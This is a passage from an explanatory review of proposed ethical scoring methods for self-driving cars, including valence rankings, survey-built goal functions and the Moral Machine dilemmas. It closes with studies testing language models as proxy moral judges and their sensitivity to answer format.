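The module evaluates only one step ahead, which is half a second in the example, and stops at the first collision. Under the article's assumption, a car that hits the child at 14.1 m/s is still travelling at 14.1 m/s afterwards, but the calculation leaves out anything the car hits next. Evans and colleagues say that accounting for further harm would be ideal, but they doubt that a car must look much beyond the immediate future, especially if doing so would slow the decision.

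They also assume that the car knows the position of every road user perfectly. The only uncertainty in the example is whether the car's manoeuvre succeeds, and they set the probabilities of success by hand. On a real road, the car would also have to recognise the pedestrian and estimate their age. If the software mistook a short adult for a child, that person would move from rank E to rank A.

### Age and rank

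That move could decide who gets hit. Suppose the pedestrian in the fast crash is an adult. The BMW now outranks the pedestrian because one of its passengers is a child. The egoist profile makes an exception only for road users who outrank the car, so it would apparently no longer spare the pedestrian. The pedestrian's protection would then depend on whether the car carried a child, because without one the BMW would rank below the pedestrian again.

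Age can also count twice. Older people tend to be hurt more badly in a crash, which strengthens their claim, and a society may separately give them a high or low valence. Evans and colleagues warn designers to keep these two effects separate. Their worked example uses age, although they note that a German ethics commission had rejected distinctions based on it. They suggest that ranking types of road user by vulnerability might satisfy such a rule.

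### Goodall's two motorcyclists

Some features are troublesome even if they have nothing to do with social status. For example, a car designed to minimise harm would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, expects many people to find this unfair, since it targets the rider who took the precaution and spares the one who did not.

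Evans and colleagues add that such a policy would discourage riders from wearing helmets and so make the roads more dangerous. They credit this argument to Goodall, although his complaint in the passage on helmets is about fairness. The opposite policy, deliberately hitting the rider without a helmet, is also a problem because it seems to punish someone for breaking the law.

The theory's two concepts, valence and claim, help identify the difficulty but don't resolve it. Suppose the crash would change each rider's speed by 10 m/s, with a 50% chance of serious injury for the helmeted rider and 75% for the other. Multiplying the speed change by their vulnerability constants, 2 and 4 respectively, gives harms of 20 and 40. If the riders have the same valence, the car protects the rider without a helmet, who has the stronger claim, and hits the helmeted one.

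Evans and colleagues consider leaving helmets out of the valences. That changes nothing in this case, because the helmet still affects the claim through the injury estimate. Designers could also ignore helmets when estimating injury, but they would then be using estimates they knew were wrong. Or they could give helmeted riders a higher valence. But valences are ranks, so an altruist car would then favour the helmeted rider no matter how little difference the helmet made to the injuries.

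### Leaving the values to society

Evans and colleagues respond to objections about whose values the car should follow by saying that the theory does not prescribe any. Their profiles and ranking are illustrations. Society would choose the real ones, which could vary by place, since one culture may honour the elderly and another the young. Evans and colleagues call these choices "entry points for human control" and say that the final decisions must represent the people they affect.

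This is a fair answer to anyone who objects only to the age table, which a regulator could easily replace. It doesn't address the problems caused by the structure around the settings. A public that voted for altruism and for putting children first would get a car that runs over a child at 51 km/h to protect its passengers. Nobody would have voted for that outcome. It follows from the severity threshold Evans and colleagues chose and from their rule for cases where every option exceeds it.

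The reply also assumes that someone can find out what society wants. Evans and colleagues ask what should happen if the data behind the valences are unfair or threaten civil rights, but leave the question open.

### What the 2023 chapter changed

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) keep the theory but reject the idea that a car makes ethical decisions. They argue that machines don't understand what their calculations mean. They imagine an autonomous coffee machine that always serves young men and never old women. The machine has no concept of age or gender, but people would rightly call the result discrimination. On this view, machine ethics consists of limits that people impose on machines, and responsibility stays with designers, manufacturers and others who put the machine to use.

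The main technical change is that a valence becomes a numerical weight that can be balanced against harm, instead of a rank that overrides it. In the motorcycle example, the harms of 20 and 40 would balance if the helmeted rider's harm counted double. With a weight below two, the car would still hit the helmeted rider, and with a weight above two, it would spare that rider. Society would have to choose the weight, but it could at least choose a middle ground.

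The chapter also replaces the two worked profiles with three rules for unavoidable crashes, each of which the companion paper had proposed without valences:

- The utilitarian rule minimises the weighted sum of everyone's expected harm.
- The contractarian rule minimises the largest expected harm, provided that the harm to others stays below a danger threshold. If no option achieves that, valences decide who has the greatest need for protection.
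- The egalitarian rule also adds up expected harm, but gives extra weight to harm that is unevenly spread.

The chapter works through no new crash, but the 2020 figures show how the first two rules would behave if everyone had the same weight. Hitting the wall gives the lowest total expected harm at both speeds, with 14.21 against 16.71 for hitting the pedestrian in the fast crash and 5.42 against 6.71 in the slow one. The utilitarian rule therefore selects the wall both times and avoids the reversal. But in the fast crash, counting the BMW passengers' harm about 25% more than everyone else's is enough to switch the rule's choice to running over the child, and about 8% is enough once the inconsistent probabilities are corrected.

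Minimising the largest expected harm favours hitting the child at both speeds. In the slow crash, the child's expected harm would be 4.51 if the car hit the child, and the passengers' would be 4.86 if it hit the wall. The rule is meant to protect whoever would be worst off, but it favours hitting the child because the harm formula does not account for the child's greater fragility. Valence weights could correct this, but they would then be compensating for a poor injury model rather than representing social acceptability.

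The contractarian rule has two further restrictions. The car must keep following the traffic code, whereas the 2020 algorithm gave avoiding harm priority over the code. The car must not endanger people who had no part in creating the situation. The second restriction would probably protect the people in the Citroën, whom the 2020 algorithm ignored. But if the wall stood behind a pavement where cars may not drive, the two restrictions together would rule out both swerves, and the car would have to hit the child.

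Valences now affect ordinary driving as well. The planner already penalizes getting close to other road users, and the chapter multiplies that penalty by the valence weight. Near someone whose claim outranks the passengers', the car slows down or keeps a greater distance. The weight falls when the passengers' claim is stronger, so the car may leave less room for a low-ranked pedestrian. Under the 2020 ranking, a car with a child inside could give an adult pedestrian less room than a car without one, on every trip and even when no crash is imminent.

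## Scores built from surveys: the ADC model and Augmented Utilitarianism

Ethical Valence Theory leaves its rankings for society to fill in, and the Munich planner does the same with its weights. Two research programmes instead start by asking people to judge traffic situations, then try to build a score from the answers. Veljko Dubljević and colleagues at North Carolina State University use the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model. A Dutch group, based mainly at Utrecht University and the research organisation TNO, uses Augmented Utilitarianism.

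### Eight versions of a drive to school

The ADC model breaks a moral judgment into who acts and why, what they do, and what results. These correspond roughly to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. If the model is right, people will find conduct acceptable when all three parts are good, as with a careful ambulance driver who obeys the rules and whose patient recovers. They will condemn it when all three are bad. The interesting cases are mixed, as when a drug dealer carefully drives a bleeding child to hospital but arrives too late.

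Dubljević argued in *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that the model describes and helps to justify moral judgments, and that it is suited to use in AI. Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues ran the first test of the model on traffic in *Morality on the road* (2025), for which they wrote two stories about ordinary drives. In one, a parent who is late for the school run approaches a yellow light.

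| | Good version | Bad version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A caring parent | An abusive parent |
| Deed | Stops at the light | Speeds up to beat the red |
| Consequence | The child gets to school on time | A minor collision, and the child misses school |

Two versions of each part make eight stories (2 × 2 × 2). The other set of eight is about a man taking his disabled mother's cat to the animal hospital. In each story, he is either kind or hostile to a stray dog, he obeys the traffic rules or ignores a stop sign, and he delivers the cat safely or has an accident.

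Each participant read one version of each story, chosen at random, and rated how morally acceptable the driver's conduct was from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely). They answered once for themselves and once for society. The two answers were so similar that the researchers averaged them.

Pflanzer and colleagues recruited philosophers with at least a master's degree through a mailing list and departments in the United States and Canada. They removed 32 of the 306 who finished because those participants gave the same number for every question in a set, leaving 274.

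Across both stories, a good deed raised the rating by 2.7 points on average, a good agent by about 2.1 and a good consequence by 1.1. The deed accounted for 9.8% of the variation in ratings, the agent for 5.1% and the consequence for 3.8%. By the usual conventions, the deed's effect is medium and the other two are small.

Nearly all of this came from the school-run story. When the two stories were analysed separately, the model explained about 49% of the variation in the school-run story and about 8% in the cat story, which is no better than chance. Pflanzer and colleagues then dropped the cat story and repeated their tests on the other one. This is a considerable setback, because they had written two stories to show that the model holds in different situations.

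The parts also interact. These are the average ratings for the school run:

| | Breaks the rule | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive parent | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Caring parent | 4.6 | 7.8 |

Stopping at the light raises an abusive parent's score by 1.8 points and a caring parent's by 3.2. A good outcome adds about 0.8 points for the abusive parent and 2.1 for the caring one. A score that added up three separate marks would not capture these differences.

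### Did utilitarians and deontologists disagree?

Pflanzer and colleagues expected philosophers' ratings to depend on their own moral theories, with deontologists giving more weight to the deed and utilitarians to the consequence. They found no significant difference. In NC State's press release *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, Dubljević says that philosophers of different schools "all reached the same conclusions" and that the findings can therefore be generalised.

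The 2025 data are too weak for that. A clustering program sorted the participants into 159 virtue ethicists, 78 utilitarians and 37 deontologists based on how they rated 11 statements about what matters morally, and nobody asked them which school they belonged to. But the "virtue ethicists" agreed with the utilitarian statements more strongly than the "utilitarians" did (5.93 against 5.53 on a seven-point scale), and with the deontological statements more strongly than the "deontologists" did (5.47 against 5.15). They look more like people who agreed with everything than like virtue ethicists. The 37 deontologists were also split across eight versions of a story, with only four or five readers per version, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

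Pflanzer and colleagues also fitted separate weights for the agent, deed and consequence to each participant and compared the groups. But each participant had rated only two stories, too few to determine three weights. The claims in the article are more cautious than those in the press release, and Pflanzer and colleagues call for studies of laypeople and of other cultures before anyone generalises.

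### The same stories on video

A larger follow-up appeared in September 2026. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) gave slightly adapted versions of the two stories to 457 ethicists, all of whom had submitted work to a bioethics journal. About half read the stories, and the others watched them as computer-generated video clips. The three schools were almost equal in size, with between 142 and 149 members each, and their judgments again did not differ. That makes the agreement between schools more believable, at least for everyday driving, where the theories rarely conflict.

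The model itself did less well. The table shows how many points the good version of each part added to the rating.

| | 2025, text | 2026, text | 2026, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent | about +2.1 | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| Good deed | +2.7 | −1.4 | +1.7 |
| Good consequence | +1.1 | +2.0 | +0.1 (not significant) |

The ethicists who read the stories rated drivers who broke the rule more highly than drivers who obeyed it. A year earlier, philosophers who read nearly the same text had rated the obedient drivers much more highly. Cecchini and colleagues admit that they have no compelling explanation, but suggest that some readers may have seen passing a stop sign as a breach of convention rather than a moral wrong. On video, a collision at the end of the drive made no detectable difference to the ratings.

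The reversal is a serious problem for turning such ratings into an ethical score. A function fitted to the readers' answers would raise a car's score for ignoring a stop sign, while one fitted to the viewers' answers would lower it, although both groups judged the same events.

In a second experiment, 146 students without training in moral philosophy stood in a room with a 360-degree screen and rated 15 clips from five stories. This time, all three parts of the model had the predicted effect. A good agent added 3.3 points to the students' ratings of personal acceptability, a good deed 0.9 and a good consequence 0.7. Character was the only part that had the predicted effect in every condition of the 2026 experiments. This may be partly because of how the stories characterise their drivers. Cecchini and colleagues point out that the two original stories open with striking scenes of cruelty,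 and that viewers may have paid less attention to what came after.

### What a car could do with an ADC score

These experiments support a model of how people judge drivers. They don't establish that those judgments are right, and even someone who trusts the judgments completely would have trouble building them into a car's software.

The two parents who speed up at the yellow light make the same movement with their cars, but the ratings are 4.6 and 2.9. Scoring that movement would require information about what sort of parent is driving, which no camera can provide. If the car is driving itself, it has no character to assess. Cecchini and colleagues suggest using driving style as a substitute, for example how sharply the car brakes and whether it is courteous at junctions. This seems worth studying, but their participants rated child abuse and violence towards a dog, and we cannot simply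 apply the weight people give to those acts to harsh braking.

Another problem is that the stories include the consequences of the drive, but a car has to choose before it knows them, so it needs ratings of risky choices whose outcome is still unknown. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are exposed to moral luck, the tendency to blame an unlucky driver more than a lucky one who took the same risk.

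A proposed future ethics setting would give each part of the ADC model a number between 0 and 1 and a weight. In *Moral Complexity in Traffic*, Cecchini and Dubljević also develop the model for automated driving, seeking a framework to combine several moral considerations and check whether they are consistent. But in September 2026, Cecchini and colleagues still described moving from judging drivers to guiding an algorithm as a task for future research.

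### A goal function that society fills in

Augmented Utilitarianism, which Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester proposed in 2019, begins with the algorithm. Like classical utilitarianism, it chooses the option with the highest total, but it lets a society decide what goes into the total instead of counting only welfare. The formula that results is called a goal function. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

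U(x) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

Here x is a state of the world that an action would lead to, and Aᵢ is a moral attribute of that state, such as the injury to a pedestrian. The function uᵢ converts the attribute into a value, and wᵢ is the attribute's weight. The car calculates U for each available action and chooses the action with the highest U.

Augmented Utilitarianism's developers call it non-normative because it describes a society's values without prescribing any. That is true of the survey stage, but once a car acts on the function, somebody has decided that the car should follow those values. The developers assign that decision to a legislature or similar body, which also appoints the people whose views determine the function.

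### Which attributes matter

In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (2025), Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues took their first list of attributes from medical ethics. They reasoned that a car that must endanger either a child or an adult is like a doctor with only enough medicine for one patient. The ten attributes included "fair innings", the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain span of life, so the young have a stronger claim than the old.

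They recruited 100 people on a university campus, all under 35, and paid them €10 each. Participants considered pairs of scenarios, one critical (life or death) and one not. In one critical scenario, an empty car with broken brakes approaches a supermarket cashier and a lawyer on a crossing. For each scenario, participants rated the relevance of every attribute from 1 to 5.

| Attribute | Critical | Non-critical |
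|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability, such as a disability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| The person's responsibility for the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Choosing by lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Avoiding damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
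| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

The weight given to car damage changes most. Such damage hardly counts when lives are at stake, but ranks second only to physical harm when they are not. Legality also matters more in ordinary driving. Gros and colleagues conclude that a goal function may need different weights for the two kinds of situation.

About half of the participants thought the list was incomplete. Based on their suggestions, the researchers added energy efficiency and environmental harm, which covers damage to animals, property and nature.

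These ratings are not yet weights, because a person can rate both legality and injury as highly relevant without having decided how much injury must be avoided to justify breaking the law. The method also averages each attribute's ratings within each scenario that involves it and reports the highest average, because the aim was to learn whether the attribute ever matters.

### Setting the weights

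To find the weights, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, most of them students, for *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They excluded two after attention checks. Each participant made 24 choices from a pool of 30. Each choice presented two possible actions by a car in a table of six attributes, and participants could also reject both. The attributes, each with four levels, were physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility, fair innings, legality and environmental harm.

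A statistical program then looked for the weights that made the participants' actual choices most probable. It used a logit model, in which the chance that someone picks option 1 over option 2 depends on the difference between their totals:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(U₂ − U₁))

If the totals are equal, the chance is 50%. If option 1 is ahead by one point, it is 73%.

The finished goal function has two stages:

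- If one action would cause at most a minor injury and the other a severe injury or death, the car takes the first, whatever the other attributes are.
- If both actions fall on the same side of that line, the car adds up the weights for all six attributes and takes the action with the higher total. It uses one set of weights when both actions cause at most minor injury and another when both are severe.

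The first stage works much like a constraint in a motion planner. It is based on a pilot study in which physical harm dominated people's choices. The main experiment did not test it, because participants never had to choose between a minor injury and a severe one.

### Scoring two actions

Gros and colleagues illustrate the questionnaire with a choice between two actions. Each would cause a minor injury and low distress, so the second stage applies and uses the non-critical weights.

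| Attribute | Action 1 | Weight | Action 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Minor injury | −0.03 | Minor injury | −0.03 |
| Psychological harm | Low distress | −0.19 | Low distress | −0.19 |
| Victim's responsibility | Victim of outside factors, such as a push | −0.91 | Not responsible | −0.72 |
| Fair innings | Fully lived life (80 or over) | −0.48 | Partial life (20 to 49) | −0.63 |
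| Legality | Minor infraction | −0.58 | Severe violation | −0.99 |
| Environmental harm | High | −1.00 | Minimal | −0.34 |
| **Total** | | **−3.19** | | **−2.90** |

Action 2 has the higher total, so the car would take it, even though it means something like running a red light. The difference of 0.29 implies that about 57% of people would agree with that choice.

Environmental harm decides which action scores higher. Without that row, the totals are −2.19 and −2.56, and action 1 wins. Yet when asked which attributes a car should never consider, participants named environmental harm more often than any other (23%). One could defend the function by saying that people's choices reveal more than their opinions do, which is the reason for using choices. But someone who thinks a car should not weigh a toppled lamp post against a person's injury would want that opinion to count too.

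The weights for severe cases give stranger results. Suppose a car can either stay within the law and kill someone, or briefly cross into a bus lane and injure someone severely, with everything else equal. The first option totals −0.70, because death has a weight of −0.70 and a fully legal action has a weight of 0. The second totals −1.26, because severe injury has a weight of +0.45 and a minor infraction has a weight of −1.71. The car would stay out of the bus lane and kill someone, because that option has the higher total.

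This result more likely reflects badly estimated weights than what the participants wanted. All of them said that a car should always consider physical harm, but only 13% said the same of legality. Only 12 of the 30 choices involved severe harm, and the program had to estimate 23 numbers from the participants' answers. With so few combinations, it can hardly separate the effect of an infraction from the effects of whatever else appeared with it. The same set of weights also penalises a minor infraction more than a moderate one, which is another sign of poor estimation.

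### How well the function matches people's choices

Gros and colleagues noticed that many weights were entangled and produced a smaller version with about 14 numbers for each kind of situation. They report that all the remaining weights had the expected sign. It correctly predicted which of the two actions a participant chose in 63.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure does not apply to the full set of weights used in the examples above.

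They tested it by fitting the function to four-fifths of the answers and predicting the rest, five times. The results ranged from 57.5% to 66.6%. However, they split the data by individual answer, not by scenario, as the sizes of the five parts show, so the function was almost certainly predicting new answers to questions it had already been fitted to. It is unknown how well the function would handle new traffic situations, as it would need to in a car.

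Some of the errors are unavoidable because the participants disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.29, and the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.67. To their credit, Gros and colleagues report this figure, which they say studies in the field rarely do. They see the disagreement as a normal feature of moral life and suggest that future studies look for subgroups with their own goal functions. Separate functions would describe people better, but a car can't follow several at once, so someone would still have to choose between them.

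The function also has no separate entry for the number of victims, so it scores one death the same as five. Several participants complained that it left out injuries to the car's own passengers. Like the ADC stories, it covers only known outcomes, so it would need probabilities such as the Munich planner's to compare a small chance of death with a large chance of a bruise.

### The two programmes compared

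| | ADC model | Augmented Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 274 philosophers, 457 ethicists, 146 students | 100 people on a campus, then 89, mostly students |
| What they judged | The conduct of a human driver | The action of a self-driving car |
| Stakes | Everyday trips with, at worst, a minor collision | From no harm to death |
| Attributes | Three, each good or bad | Six, each with four levels |
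| Result | Effects on a rating from 1 to 10 | A formula that ranks actions |
| Readiness for a car | No procedure yet for scoring a car's action | Can be computed if the car knows all six attributes; tests in simulation planned |

Gros and colleagues say that the ADC model often does not specify which attributes belong under each of its three headings. Pflanzer and colleagues reply in effect that their model is more closely tailored to self-driving cars. Gros and colleagues have the stronger case, because anyone can run, criticise and correct their formula.

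Augmented Utilitarianism is supposed to combine virtue ethics with the other two theories by including the agent, but its goal function has no term for the agent. In the first study, the agent's attributes were arrival time and damage to the car, which have little to do with virtue, and neither was among the final six attributes. The ADC experiments of 2026, by contrast, found that the driver's character affected people's judgments more reliably than anything else. The two programmes asked different questions, which may explain why their results differ so much on what the public cares about on the road.

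Both depend on facts that a car would struggle to establish. The goal function requires information on whether a pedestrian stepped out carelessly or was pushed, how old they are and whether they will be traumatised. Gros and colleagues also recognise that a car would have to determine in real time whether a situation is critical, and that it would apply the wrong weights if it made a mistake.

Their next step is to show people simulated decisions made with the function, and the reasons for them, then revise the function where people object. This would be a far more informative test than predicting survey answers. For example, participants would presumably object at once if they saw the car kill someone to stay out of a bus lane.

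### Training a car on people's preferences

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a driving system trained on moral preferences, but it uses neither the ADC model nor Augmented Utilitarianism. It applies reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method common in chatbot development. People compare pairs of responses, a "reward model" learns to predict which one they prefer, and the system then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

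The researchers wrote 200 emergencies in which a car can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two raters of college age or background, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, picked the more ethical action from each pair they were shown. The system was trained on a reward based 70% on preferences learned from these choices and 30% on basic safety rules. In tests, it chose the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians 42.5% of the time. A version trained without the human feedback peaked at 90.3%.

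Mbrice and colleagues conclude that their raters preferred self-sacrifice and inaction to minimising casualties, and that the system faithfully learned this. If so, it would show that people's preferences and a moral theory can call for different actions from a car. But noise in the feedback could explain the results at least as well, and more simply. The researchers' own training curves show the reward model fitting this noise, which is unsurprising with two raters. The trained system also never swerved left, although that action had the fewest casualties in half of the scenarios. A preference for inaction might explain why a car stays on course too often, but not why it would swerve right and never left.

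The 42.5% measures agreement with a casualty count, which no one had asked the raters to apply. To test whether the system had learned the raters' morality, the researchers would have to compare its choices with theirs on scenarios it had not seen.

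## The Moral Machine dilemmas and language models as moral judges

Mbrice and colleagues trained their driving system on the choices of two raters. The largest collection of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Researchers have since given the same dilemmas to language models, partly to find out whether a model could act as a proxy judge, giving ethical judgments in place of the people whose views are wanted.

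### Thirteen crashes per session

Each dilemma had two outcomes. In one, the car killed a group of one to five characters and spared another group. In the other, it spared the first group and killed the second. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking an outcome.

A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 included two for each of six features: gender, age, physical fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the number of characters. In every dilemma, the website also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

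This random variation allowed Awad and colleagues to separate the effects of nine features. For each feature they calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age, it is

AMCE = P(spared if young) − P(spared if elderly)

averaged over everything else that varied. The result was 0.49. If a dilemma sets a young group against an elderly one, that means visitors saved the young about 74.5% of the time and the elderly about 25.5%.

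The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preferences for saving pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Nearly half a million visitors also filled in a survey about themselves. Their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion slightly changed the strength of some preferences but reversed none.

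### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their nine AMCEs were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

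The preferences for saving the young and for saving high-status characters were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and for the physically fit. All three clusters favoured law-abiding pedestrians to about the same degree.

Some of these differences correlate with social conditions. People in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly favoured sparing high-status characters. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may influence people's moral preferences. If so, a car that weighted lives by local preferences would reproduce the country's inequality in its choice of victims, which seems a good reason not to copy the survey answers directly.

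Awad and colleagues don't recommend copying their respondents' preferences. Because the respondents chose to take part, they warn policymakers against treating the data as the final word on what a society wants. They accept that a government may rule out distinctions based on age, as the German ethics commission had already done, but say it should prepare to explain itself when a car kills children whom most people would have saved.

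The website also gave visitors no way to say that the car should ignore age, gender or status. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that most people choose equal treatment when it is an option. Some of the weaker preferences may therefore show how people lean when forced to discriminate, rather than that they want cars to discriminate.

### Approving of a car one would not buy

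Three of the researchers behind the Moral Machine had already found that people's answers depend on whether they are asked as citizens or as customers. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports this finding from six online surveys of US residents.

In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

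The third survey asked people to imagine riding with a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on the whole, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would make it was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs. People in the last survey were also less likely to buy a self-driving car if the law required it to minimise casualties, with a median likelihood of 21, compared with 59 without such a law.

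Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want others to ride in cars that would sacrifice their passengers while they themselves ride in cars that protect them. They warn that a law requiring such sacrifice could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the adoption of safer cars. Whether it would do so depends on whether people would act on their survey answers. The surveys described a relative's death just before asking about a purchase, which would not happen at a car dealership. People who hail a robotaxi also do not choose its software.

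The surveys are still a reason for caution when fitting an ethical score to public opinion, because the sacrifice would score high if the score were based on what people call moral and low if it were based on what they would buy.

### What a designer could learn from a dilemma

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that the trolley problem is a poor model for programming self-driving cars. A person in a trolley case decides alone and on the spot, but many parties can decide in advance how to program a car and consider a wide range of situations. Trolley cases also set aside legal and moral responsibility and, as Goodall had objected, uncertainty.

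Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that a car with enough control to choose its victims would often have enough control to avoid the crash. He thought mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing, deserved more attention. In deciding how fast the car should approach, a designer has to weigh safety against mobility, and every car that runs the software will repeat that choice.

Geoff Keeling, who criticized Leben's maximin rule, defended trolley cases in 2020. He argued that they can be useful even if no car ever faces one, because a simplified case isolates a moral consideration, much as a laboratory experiment isolates a cause. In his view, what philosophers learn from these cases can inform decisions under risk.

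Nobody expects a car to face six pedestrians with exactly the chances of survival in Keeling's own objection to maximin, for example, yet the case shows clearly what is wrong with the rule. Awad and colleagues defend dilemmas differently, arguing that the frequency of such crashes is extremely hard to estimate, but that people need to agree on the answers beforehand however rare the crashes are.

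Keeling's defence works better for dilemmas that test a principle than for a website that counts reactions. A motion planner that treated children differently would need a number for how much more a child's risk should count. Someone who thinks a child's life matters 1% more than an adult's and someone who thinks it matters ten times as much would both click to save the child. The AMCE treats their clicks alike, so it cannot determine whether the planner should impose a 2% risk on a child or a 3% risk on an adult.

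The Moral Machine is most useful to designers for predicting public anger. For example, they can use it to predict that many people will object to a car that saves a dog instead of a person. It does not provide weights for the risks of ordinary driving, and it did not require respondents to give reasons that others could examine.

### Fifty-two models take the test

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) first tested four language models on the dilemmas. The prompt described both outcomes in words and asked the model to reply only "Case 1" or "Case 2". *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models, giving most of them 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios.

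They calculated the nine AMCEs for each model and measured how far these were from the human ones:

D = √ Σ (mₖ − hₖ)²

Here mₖ is the model's AMCE for feature k, and hₖ is the human AMCE. The table compares people with the GPT-4 family on six features.

| Preference for sparing | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| The larger group | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| The law-abiding | 0.3 | 0.6 |
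| The physically fit | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |

These six gaps alone give a distance of about 0.8. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 had the smallest distance of any model, at 0.6. The two smaller Gemma 2 models had the largest, at 2.0.

A program that answered at random would have an AMCE of zero for every feature, which would put it about 1.1 to 1.2 from the human values. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and the median open-source model were all at 1.2, so by this measure they matched people no better than random answers would. The median commercial model, at 0.9, did only somewhat better.

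Ahmad and Takemoto worry that many models have more extreme preferences than people do. But the human figures are averages over millions of visitors who disagreed with each other and sometimes clicked carelessly. A person who always saved humans over pets would have an AMCE of 1.0, higher than GPT-4's. Models may look more extreme partly because the test compares a single respondent with an average of many people.

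### Size, reasoning and updates

Larger models' judgments were generally closer to people's. Llama models with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while most smaller ones had distances of 1.1 to 1.6. Open-source models with more than 10 billion parameters did as well as commercial models.

Newer versions were not reliably closer to human preferences. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's distance from them rose from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had an AMCE for pedestrians of −0.7 in its early versions, which indicates a strong preference for passengers, and +0.7 in a later one. If a company used such a model to judge its cars, a routine update could reverse the verdicts.

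*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) repeated the comparison with 75 model configurations, almost all from 2024 and 2025. The distance between the models' judgments and people's fell in proportion to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large was about 21% closer to people, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones. Release date made no detectable difference after accounting for size.

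Model size accounted for about half of the variation, and Takemoto had to rely on published guesses for the sizes of commercial models. The result also concerns agreement with the average visitor to one website. That visitor favoured high-status characters over low-status ones, so a model that ignored status would match the average less closely.

### A habit of answering "Case 1"

A more basic problem is that some models' answers hardly depend on what the cases say. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the software used in Takemoto's first study distributed the features unevenly between the two cases. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to hold firm moral views. For example, choosing Case 1 counted as preferring the larger group about three-quarters of the time, and as preferring pedestrians every time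 the dilemma set them against passengers.

Ahmad and Takemoto say they generated their scenarios with the earlier method. If they kept the same software, some of their distances reflect answering habits, such as favouring one label. The reversal in Gemini 1.5 Flash concerned pedestrians and passengers, the feature that the software failed to balance, so the model could have switched from favouring one label to favouring the other.

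Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and then asked each question in 16 formats that should not affect the answer. They swapped the order of the cases, relabelled them "(A)" and "(B)", or changed the punctuation. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gave the same answer all 16 times in 12.6% of scenarios. For three smaller models, the figure was between 0 and 1.3%.

The larger model was much steadier on some features than on others. Swapping the order of the cases changed its answer 4% of the time when they differed only in species, but 76% of the time when they differed only in gender. It seems to have had a tendency to save humans over pets but no settled view on gender. Having no settled view on gender might be right for a model that judges self-driving cars.

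### Asking newer models in several ways

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 established moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. The dilemmas covered topics such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person for others.

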